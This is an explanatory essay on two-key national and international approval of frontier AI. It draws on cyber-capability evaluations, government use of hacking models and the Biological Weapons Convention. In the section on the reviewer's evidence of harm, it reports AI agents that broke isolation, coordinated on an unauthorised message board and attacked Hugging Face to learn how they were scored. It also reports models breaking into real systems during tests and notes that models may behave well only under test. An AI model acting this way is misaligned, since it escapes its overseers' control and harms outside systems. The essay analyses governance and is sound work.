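# When national security and international catastrophic-risk review conflict over frontier AI

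## What are the two keys, and when do they disagree?

Two-key approval is a proposed way of controlling the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A developer would need permission from both its home government and an international body before training or releasing such a model. The name comes from safes and missile controls that work only when two people turn separate keys. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to refuse this permission.

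In a hypothetical case, a laboratory applies to train a new model. Its government approves the application because it wants the military's cyber command to use the model to break into an adversary's computer networks. The international reviewer has a cyber test, which a model fails if it could attack a power grid or a hospital system with little human help. The reviewer refuses the application because the laboratory's plans lead it to expect that this model will fail. The government and the reviewer may agree about what the model will be able to do. Network intrusion is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves protective or civilian purposes as well as harmful ones, and the government wants the same skill that the reviewer wants to keep from spreading.

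### Models, tests and licences

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators need a more precise definition, and several exist. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts models that were trained with the most computing power so far and may endanger national security. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define frontier models by traits such as general-purpose use, costly development and dual-use capabilities. The US government's definition is narrower. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber skill.

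Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and retrain it, whether or not the developer agrees. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do. To measure cyber skill, for example, evaluators might have the model attack a closed practice network and record how far it gets.

Licensing ties such tests to a veto. Carpenter and Ezell, who prefer the term "approval regulation", define it as a regime in which a firm must run tests before some later step, such as putting a product on sale, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Their main example is drug approval. Many AI laws have no such veto and instead impose duties such as reporting, which are much weaker than a duty to ask permission. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI),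 a think tank, describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The national key is the home state's power to approve or refuse a model's training or release. The home state is whichever state has legal authority over the developer or over the computers used for training. In the United States this key is informal. Under the executive order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, calls the resulting framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and has not made it public. A bill that would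 let the government block unsafe models was still a Senate draft in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The international key would be the same power held by an international body, but it does not exist. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their job is to assess evidence and build agreement, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, but mentions no power to refuse a model. The United States and China did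 not sign the call. Days later Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the minister believed it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions could still set safeguards.

Some private drafts do contain a veto. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent superhuman AI, has written a model agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), larger training runs would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, which gives each of the two rivals a key. The draft treaty *Article IV* is closer to the scheme described here, since an international agency could deny a run before it began, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development.

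### Before training, before internal use, before release

The two authorities could give or withhold permission at different points in a model's life, and the choice of point matters a good deal. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) imagines separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the deployment, but notes that a regulator could also issue a single licence at deployment, with conditions on how the developer had trained the model. When a government wants a model for itself, the model's first use inside the laboratory or a ministry should require separate permission.

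Before training, there is no model to test, so a reviewer can judge only the developer's plans for computing power, data and building security, and perhaps the results from smaller models. Belfield points out that people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deployment, so governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger. He compares approving a training run to the permits that regulators already require for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. His argument assumes that capability will keep tracking computing power, and he concedes that it would be much weaker if better algorithms broke the link. In the laboratory's case, the reviewer's refusal is therefore a forecast, and the government can fairly reply that nobody has seen this model fail a test.

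Waiting for proof is risky because by the time it arrives, the weights exist and can be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicine. There is little risk of anyone seizing a drug that never reaches the market for another use, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights has the whole product. Smith makes the same point about a poorly secured computing cluster, from which a competing country could steal a frontier system before any rule on deployment applied. A refusal after training also leaves someone to guard the weights or delete them, and the cyber command seems unlikely to volunteer to delete them.

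Internal use can harm outsiders too. According to Stanciuc, the statement by the 21 countries cites recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. The developers may not have released anything at that point. The gate on internal use matters most for the laboratory's model, because the cyber command would run it on its own computers and has no intention of releasing it. An international body whose consent was needed only for release would never hear of the case.

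Regulators have the most evidence at release, and they can do more then than approve or refuse. Belfield suggests that a regulator could ask for more tests, stronger protections or further training. Smith would have evaluations run at intervals during training, again before deployment, and then continuously. But Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons to distrust a pass. Testers look for the failures they can imagine, much as banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well under test and differently in use. Users can then alter the model after approval by retraining it or connecting it to other software. In the example, the laboratory could submit a version that refuses requests to attack networks, and the cyber command could train the refusals away the following week.

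### What each authority is looking for

A government deciding on the laboratory's application wants to know whether the model will give it an advantage over rivals and help it defend its own systems. The executive order puts both aims in one sentence, "national security" alongside "global AI dominance". Refusal could leave the government behind, since a rival may train an equivalent model anyway. The government also has reason to keep the model's capabilities secret, because an adversary who learned of them might repair the flaws the model was meant to exploit, and an application to an international body could leak that information. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, lists as unresolved whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments at all.

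The international reviewer first considers harm that crosses borders. It asks whether criminals could steal the weights and use them against hospitals in countries that had no say, whether an attack could spread past its target, and whether the model could act outside its operators' control. An advantage over rivals counts for little in this review, because what one member state gains another loses.

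These concerns overlap, since the home state would also suffer from a theft and an international body has reason to care about defence. State secretary Aerdts (2026) told the Dutch parliament that AI models let attackers find and exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale, and also let defenders find and patch flaws faster. The government can therefore treat a high score on a cyber evaluation as a reason to approve, while the reviewer treats it as a reason to refuse.

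### The four combinations

| Home state | International body | What happens under a two-key rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The laboratory proceeds. Both may still be wrong, especially if they relied on the same tests. |
| No | No | The laboratory stops, and the home state enforces the refusal. |
| No | Yes | The laboratory stops, and outsiders who wanted the model go without. |
| Yes | No | The rule forbids the model, and the state that would have to enforce the ban wants it built. |

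The two mixed results differ greatly in how easily the refusal can be enforced. When the home state refuses, its own courts and police can enforce the decision, and the international body has no obvious reason to force a model on an unwilling country. When the home state approves and the international body refuses, the courts and police answer to the government that wants the model, and the computers are on its territory. The international body can publish its objection and appeal to other states. It might also be able to restrict the supply of chips, as Belfield proposes for countries without certified regulation, but it cannot enter the data centre to enforce its refusal. Governments are also most likely to insist on the models with the strongest dual-use capabilities, which are the ones a reviewer is most likely to refuse.

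The reverse case, in which a home state withholds what outsiders want, has already roughly happened. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut the models down for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Aerdts told parliament that the Dutch government had received no warning. The United States has since lifted the restrictions. No international body had approved the models, so the case involved only one of the two keys, but it shows that a home state's refusal can end access for everyone else.

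### Facts, values and authority

People on opposite sides of such a conflict tend to argue about several things at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), for example, Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw in its model's protections was, a question of fact. It also denied that a flaw of that size could justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, a judgement about how much risk is worth taking. And it objected to the process, while accepting that government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute.

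In the laboratory's case, the factual dispute is over how capable the model will be and how well the laboratory can protect the weights. Evidence can narrow this dispute up to a point, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to many of the harms from AI, and they suspect there are some harms nobody has thought of.

The dispute over values is about whose risk counts, and it can persist even when both sides agree on the facts. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to its home state, and a theft of the weights would cost the world $2 trillion, with a tenth of the damage falling on the home state. The government and the reviewer agree that the chance of a theft is 1 percent, so the expected loss is $20 billion worldwide, including $2 billion at home. A government that counts only its own losses approves because the $10 billion benefit exceeds its $2 billion expected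 loss, while a reviewer that counts everyone's losses refuses because the worldwide expected loss is larger than the benefit.

In general, if B is the benefit, L the worldwide loss, p the probability of that loss and s the home state's share of it, the two disagree whenever psL < B < pL. With the numbers above, they disagree when the probability is between 0.5 and 5 percent. Below that range both approve, and above it both refuse. More testing resolves the disagreement only if it moves the estimate out of the range. The reviewer may well give military advantage no weight, which would widen the range because it would then refuse at probabilities below 0.5 percent too.

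The government and the reviewer can also disagree about who has the authority to decide. The government might accept the reviewer's estimate of the danger, and even its way of counting the victims, and still hold that no foreign official may veto its military equipment. A small neighbouring state might think the model safe and still insist that the government should have consulted its neighbours. Neither position depends on the test results, so even an excellent cyber evaluation would not change either.

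## Why do governments want AI that can break into computer systems?

Governments want these models to protect their own networks and to get into other people's, and one model can do both. In the example, the international reviewer's cyber test fails any model that could attack a power grid or a hospital system with little human help. This is a problem for the reviewer because a model that was very good at protecting power grids would probably fail too.

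### Why a good defender fails the test

Almost all software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over private files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a correction that removes the vulnerability. Someone writing a patch starts the same way as someone writing an exploit, by reading the code, guessing where its author assumed something false, and running the program to check the guess.

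Attackers and defenders do different things once they have found a flaw, but both need to be able to exploit it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, but a reviewer who failed models only for skill at exploitation would also reject models that help defenders. An automated search turns up long lists of suspected flaws, many of them harmless, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, raised few false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried the model, also found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious one, which helped them choose which minor flaws to fix first.

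Anthropic's models have become better at both finding and exploiting security flaws in the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 22 flaws using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Mythos Preview then found 271 in a later version of the browser, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which both models tried to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do this, and that general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If they are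 right, a developer cannot satisfy the reviewer simply by leaving hacking out of the training.

The available tests make the problem worse. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to compare models, and only one of them, a Microsoft test of how well models write rules for detecting intrusions, deals explicitly with defence. A reviewer who relied on tests like these would find far more evidence of danger than of how a refusal would harm defenders.

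Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same AI skills, though. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if a model breaks something on a stranger's network, but a hospital has to keep its systems running while it repairs them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated bug-finding tools, but concede that attackers may gain more at first.

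### How capable was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and software maintainers instead of releasing it to the public. Its researchers had tested the model by giving it a program's source code, in a computing environment with no internet connection, and a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues report that it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Searching OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

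Outsiders could not verify much of this at the time, because more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it already had them. It also paid security professionals to check the model's reports by hand. In 89 percent of 198 reports, their severity rating exactly matched the model's.

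The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must link many steps into one attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

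Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the range that resembles ordinary office computing, so the failure is little evidence of how it would perform against a power station's equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. A licence that named only "Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions, so a two-key rule would have to specify when an updated model needs new approval.

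These ranges were easier than a well-run company network. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, which is roughly what the reviewer in the example needs to know.

Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and found the clearest improvement in exploitation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a test that university researchers built from 41 old flaws in a browser component. Mythos Preview gained full control of the component in 21 cases, while no other model did so in any case under the same conditions. The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. The maintainers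 of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI suspects that some of the surge in discoveries elsewhere came from companies spending far more on the search.

### The models of late 2026

By December AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted weak path for models to find, and it follows many good security practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it with a security firm, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it finished, and the still older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing. The institute agreed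 with OpenAI that both Astra models reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy still had no security team watching and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in part of a common browser and took control of that part, but the testers had switched off a protection that ordinary users have. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, with tests of other developers' models to follow. Even so, AI models improved a lot between The Last Ones in April and Zero Energy in December, and a reviewer who had set a cyber threshold in the spring would have had to rethink it by winter.

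AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model, and they can make the public version much less useful to an attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing with safeguards on measures what the public could get from the company's service, while testing with them off measures what someone could do with stolen weights. Testing with them off also measures what the cyber command would receive, since a military customer would be unlikely to accept a model that refused to attack networks.

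### Which governments are using them?

Most of the evidence about spy agencies' use of such AI comes from unnamed sources. In April 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop*, citing two such sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. One of them said that use was spreading within the Defense Department, which was arguing in court at the time that the company's tools threatened national security. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other organisations that had it were looking for flaws in their own systems.

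In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working at the agency to adapt the model, and possible targets included networks in China and Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. The Decoder's summary does not identify the newspaper's sources, so the offensive use is much less certain than the test results.

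Britain has been more open, at least about defence. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through AISI. In the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the British government describes testing frontier models to protect its departments' networks.

There is evidence that China is interested in this capability, but little evidence about which models the state uses. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Since 2021 Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days, which can let the state learn of them early. China's top intelligence official has voiced concern about frontier AI's effect on cybersecurity, according to Martin's September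 article. None of this establishes that China has a model as strong as Mythos.

Better defence may increase governments' demand for such AI. An exploit stops working on a computer once the flaw it uses is patched, so an agency that relies on exploits has to keep replacing them. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC describes software companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and maintainers of the Linux operating system patching more than a thousand in a month. If defenders use AI to patch flaws faster, the agency will lose exploits faster and want a newer model to find replacements.

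### The reviewer's evidence of harm

Some of the harm the reviewer fears has already happened during testing. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

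Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though without trying to conceal it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a similar failure during one of the institute's own routine evaluations, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems over the summer. Martin reports that most of the companies' cases involved basic methods, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

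These incidents give the reviewer good reason to doubt that the model would stay within its orders during an operation. The government could reply that they were failures of containment and that the remedy is a better-sealed test site. That is a reasonable answer for testing, but in an operation the cyber command would connect the model to foreign networks on purpose and then depend on it to follow orders.

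Attacks by people rose later. In September, and again in early November, British officials saw record numbers of patches but no matching increase in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these testing tools. The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

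This supports the reviewer's general worry that attack skill spreads. It is a weaker argument for refusing the cyber command's model, because the attackers used what they could download or buy rather than secret models or stolen weights.

### What does refusing one model achieve?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best of these models trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability. The Decoder puts the gap at about four months in a separate comparison by the AI Security Institute. The institute cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. One long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The institute found the open models' safeguards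 largely ineffective.

Rivals with closed models can catch up even faster. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), or 3 of 10 according to the AI Security Institute's later account. A refusal that binds only one laboratory therefore delays the release of a similar model that anyone can download by perhaps half a year, and delays a competitor by less.

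If an equivalent open-weight model will soon appear, refusal prevents less harm and the government gives up less benefit, so the reviewer and the government can still disagree. In the earlier example, the model was worth $10 billion to its home state, and the expected loss from theft was $20 billion worldwide, including $2 billion at home. Suppose that the benefit and the risk both accrue evenly over two years, and that an equivalent open-weight model appears after six months whatever the reviewer decides. Refusal then prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, or $5 billion. It also costs the government only a quarter of the benefit, or $2.5 billion, because the cyber command can download the open model when it arrives. The reviewer still refuses because $5 billion is more than $2.5 billion, while the government still approves because its own share of the prevented loss is only $0.5 billion.

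The benefit and the risk would not be spread evenly, and the early months may matter most. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix important software before similar models became widely available, which Cheng and colleagues expected to happen within 6 to 12 months of May 2026. An outright refusal would deny defenders that head start. If a similar open-weight model arrived on schedule, attackers could use it against software that nobody had checked with an equally capable tool. This favours a narrower permission that lets trusted defenders use the model and requires them to report what they find. The argument would change if the international rule bound every leading developer. Open-weight developers learn from the leaders' published methods and products, so slowing all the leaders might slow them too.

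### Is it legal, and how does Washington decide?

International law restricts how states may use cyber tools, but no general treaty bans possessing them. The United Nations Charter's prohibition on force can cover a cyberattack with effects like those of a bombing, and the laws of war protect hospitals. UN members have also endorsed voluntary norms for peacetime, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans even possessing the weapons it covers. The government in the example can therefore argue that it is asking for something lawful, and the reviewer could refuse only under a new agreement.

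Governments face a version of this conflict at home. When an agency discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, which helps protect everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. Keeping quiet went badly wrong in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Microsoft Windows exploit widely attributed to the NSA. Attackers built it into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals that May. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

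The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds or acquires a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. A board then considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence, police work or military operations. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have reasons to want the flaw fixed. The board votes if it cannot agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider at least once a year.

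The charter favours disclosure, but agreements with private sellers or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process altogether. An agency that buys an exploit may therefore never have to argue for keeping the flaw secret.

The two-key scheme could borrow a useful idea from the process and separate permission to use a model from permission to keep the flaws it finds. An international reviewer might let the cyber command run the model on condition that someone outside the command decides which flaws go to the manufacturers. The number of flaws would be a serious obstacle. According to an unclassified report to Congress, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, ten of which the board had earlier chosen to keep. Mythos Preview found thousands in a few weeks, far more than a committee of senior officials could discuss one by one. Foreign hospitals would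 also have little say. Under the charter, officials are supposed to consider the effect on relations with other countries, but everyone on the board works for the American government.

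## Can a government have a legitimate use for AI that can design dangerous biology?

A government can have a legitimate use for such AI, but only for protection or other peaceful purposes, because nearly every state has given up the right to possess biological weapons. The cyber command in the earlier example could openly tell the international reviewer that it wanted a model for attacking an adversary, but a defence ministry whose laboratory applies for a model that can design pathogens has to say that it wants the designs in order to defend against them. That may well be true, but it is very hard to check.

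The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, according to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons. Article I of the convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of kinds or in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use those agents for hostile purposes.

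Whether a state may hold the agents themselves therefore depends on its purpose. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a small culture of a bacterium that would be illegal in a weapons programme. Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment* that this test stops new technology from overtaking the treaty, but leaves open which pathogens a state may keep for studying threats, and in what quantities.

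Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention software, and a model that designs pathogens is neither a microbe nor a means of delivery. A state can therefore probably own one lawfully, though using it to develop a weapon would break the treaty. A reviewer can use the convention to rule out unacceptable reasons for wanting a model, but not to decide which models are unacceptable.

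### What do defenders want from biological AI?

Much of what governments want is uncontroversial and doesn't require anyone to design a new pathogen. At an American event in Geneva in December 2025, officials from several US departments described using AI to develop drugs and vaccines, track pandemics in real time and model threats, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. The journal article *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* classes most biodefence work as clearly benign, including detectors, air filters, decontamination and training for emergency crews.

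The same article describes a wide grey area around threat assessment, or working out what an attacker could do and whether existing defences would stop it. Threat assessment can be as harmless as writing a scenario. But a government may worry that an enemy has altered a pathogen so that the current vaccine no longer works. The surest way to find out is to test the vaccine against the altered pathogen, which the defender has to make if it cannot get a sample.

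American plans after 2001 went far in this direction. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) describes a 2004 presentation on a new federal biodefence centre. The proposed work ranged from acquiring and modifying pathogens to packaging and dispersing them, and all of it was originally meant to be classified. Colonel Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the programme, described a narrower scope in an interview that Tucker quotes. He said the centre would not make pathogens more harmful just to see what happened, but might have to investigate if validated information indicated that somebody else had done so.

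Tucker wrote in 2004 that even this was a mistake. Defenders tend to assume that an enemy would solve a problem the way they would, so they may prepare for a weapon nobody else would build. Rival states cannot see the defenders' intentions and may respond with programmes of their own. The new pathogen could also leak, most likely through a trusted employee, since a culture fits in a small vial. Tucker noted that the anthrax letters posted in the United States in autumn 2001 seemed to come from someone with biodefence experience. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

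An AI model would let the ministry do more of this work on a computer before anyone handled a microbe. That should reduce laboratory accidents, but it makes the leak problem worse in one respect, because a file of promising designs is easier to copy than a culture, and a model could produce many more designs than the ministry would need to test.

### Three secret American projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published a week before the September 11 attacks, revealed three secret projects that show how far a government may go in the name of defence.

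The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to learn how well a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs as a fine mist, would spread its contents. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy these bomblets. Its spies could not obtain one, so it had a replica built and tested. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts, and the testers filled it with a harmless substitute for germs.

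In Project Bacchus, Pentagon specialists built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. They worked only with harmless substitutes for dangerous germs.

Project Jefferson, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, included a plan to re-create a genetically modified strain of the anthrax bacterium that Russian scientists had described in a journal. The agency wanted to know whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would protect them against it. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. On the day news of the plan appeared, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that nobody in the United States had yet made the strain, but that the Pentagon planned to proceed once legal and other reviews were complete.

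Officials justified all three projects by their purpose. Clarke argued that the convention allows purely defensive work with small quantities of an agent, and government lawyers had reached similar conclusions about Clear Vision.

Clear Vision was the hardest to defend. Article I includes an exception for protective purposes in its clause on agents but not in its clause on weapons. According to Tucker, some international lawyers read the ban on munitions as unconditional, so that no state could assemble the parts of a weapon under cover of research. A State Department official likewise argued within the government that even a partial model of a germ bomb was forbidden. The CIA disagreed but ended the project in 2000.

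Jefferson had a stronger legal case, since the clause on agents does allow protective work. Russia was unpersuaded. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reported that Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior Russian munitions official, accepted that developing vaccines was legal but said that making a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban. Russian scientists had published the original experiment with the same strain and called it peaceful. When a reporter asked Clarke whether that work had complied with the treaty, she avoided the question and spoke of American concern about proliferation.

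James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members make to build confidence in one another. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret.

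The evidence suggests that the three projects were defensive. They were small, and the two that reached the testing stage used harmless substitutes. But the Soviet Union and Iraq had also called their programmes defensive, and those were large weapons programmes. Domestic oversight was also poor. Miller and colleagues reported that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the germ factory and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the work. A national key would have provided little protection in the case of Bacchus if only the agency building the factory knew there was something to approve.

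### Why did Washington reject inspections?

The convention has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added some, and by July 2001 the chairman had a compromise text. Countries would have had to declare where they did certain kinds of defensive research, and international inspectors could have visited those sites. The sites would probably have included the Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor that had tested the replica bomblet and was due to make the anthrax strain.

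On 25 July, six weeks before the projects became public, the United States told the other negotiators that it could not support the text even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full argument of the American ambassador, Donald Mahley. He mainly argued that biology has too many possible weapons sites to inspect. Inspectors can check for chemical weapons because the important ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants. In biology, almost any sizeable facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of these sites, and inspectors would have spent most of their time in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

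Mahley also worried about secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so the most to lose from visits. He saw no good way to write the declarations, because covering all biodefence work would expose sensitive information, while leaving some out would let a cheating country hide a weapons programme in the undeclared work. Drug companies also had commercial secrets to protect.

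Few other countries agreed. An official close to the talks said that the United States was the only participant that did not support the protocol (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). New Zealand's disarmament minister called the decision a serious setback (Scoop, *US biological weapons stand a serious setback*, 2001). In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), Pearson, Dando and Sims counted statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states in favour of finishing the chairman's text that year. They argued that several of Mahley's objections had no basis in the text, and that the protocol was one of several deterrents, along with export controls and the threat of punishment. On that view, inspections could be worth having even if they missed some cheats, as long as they made cheating riskier.

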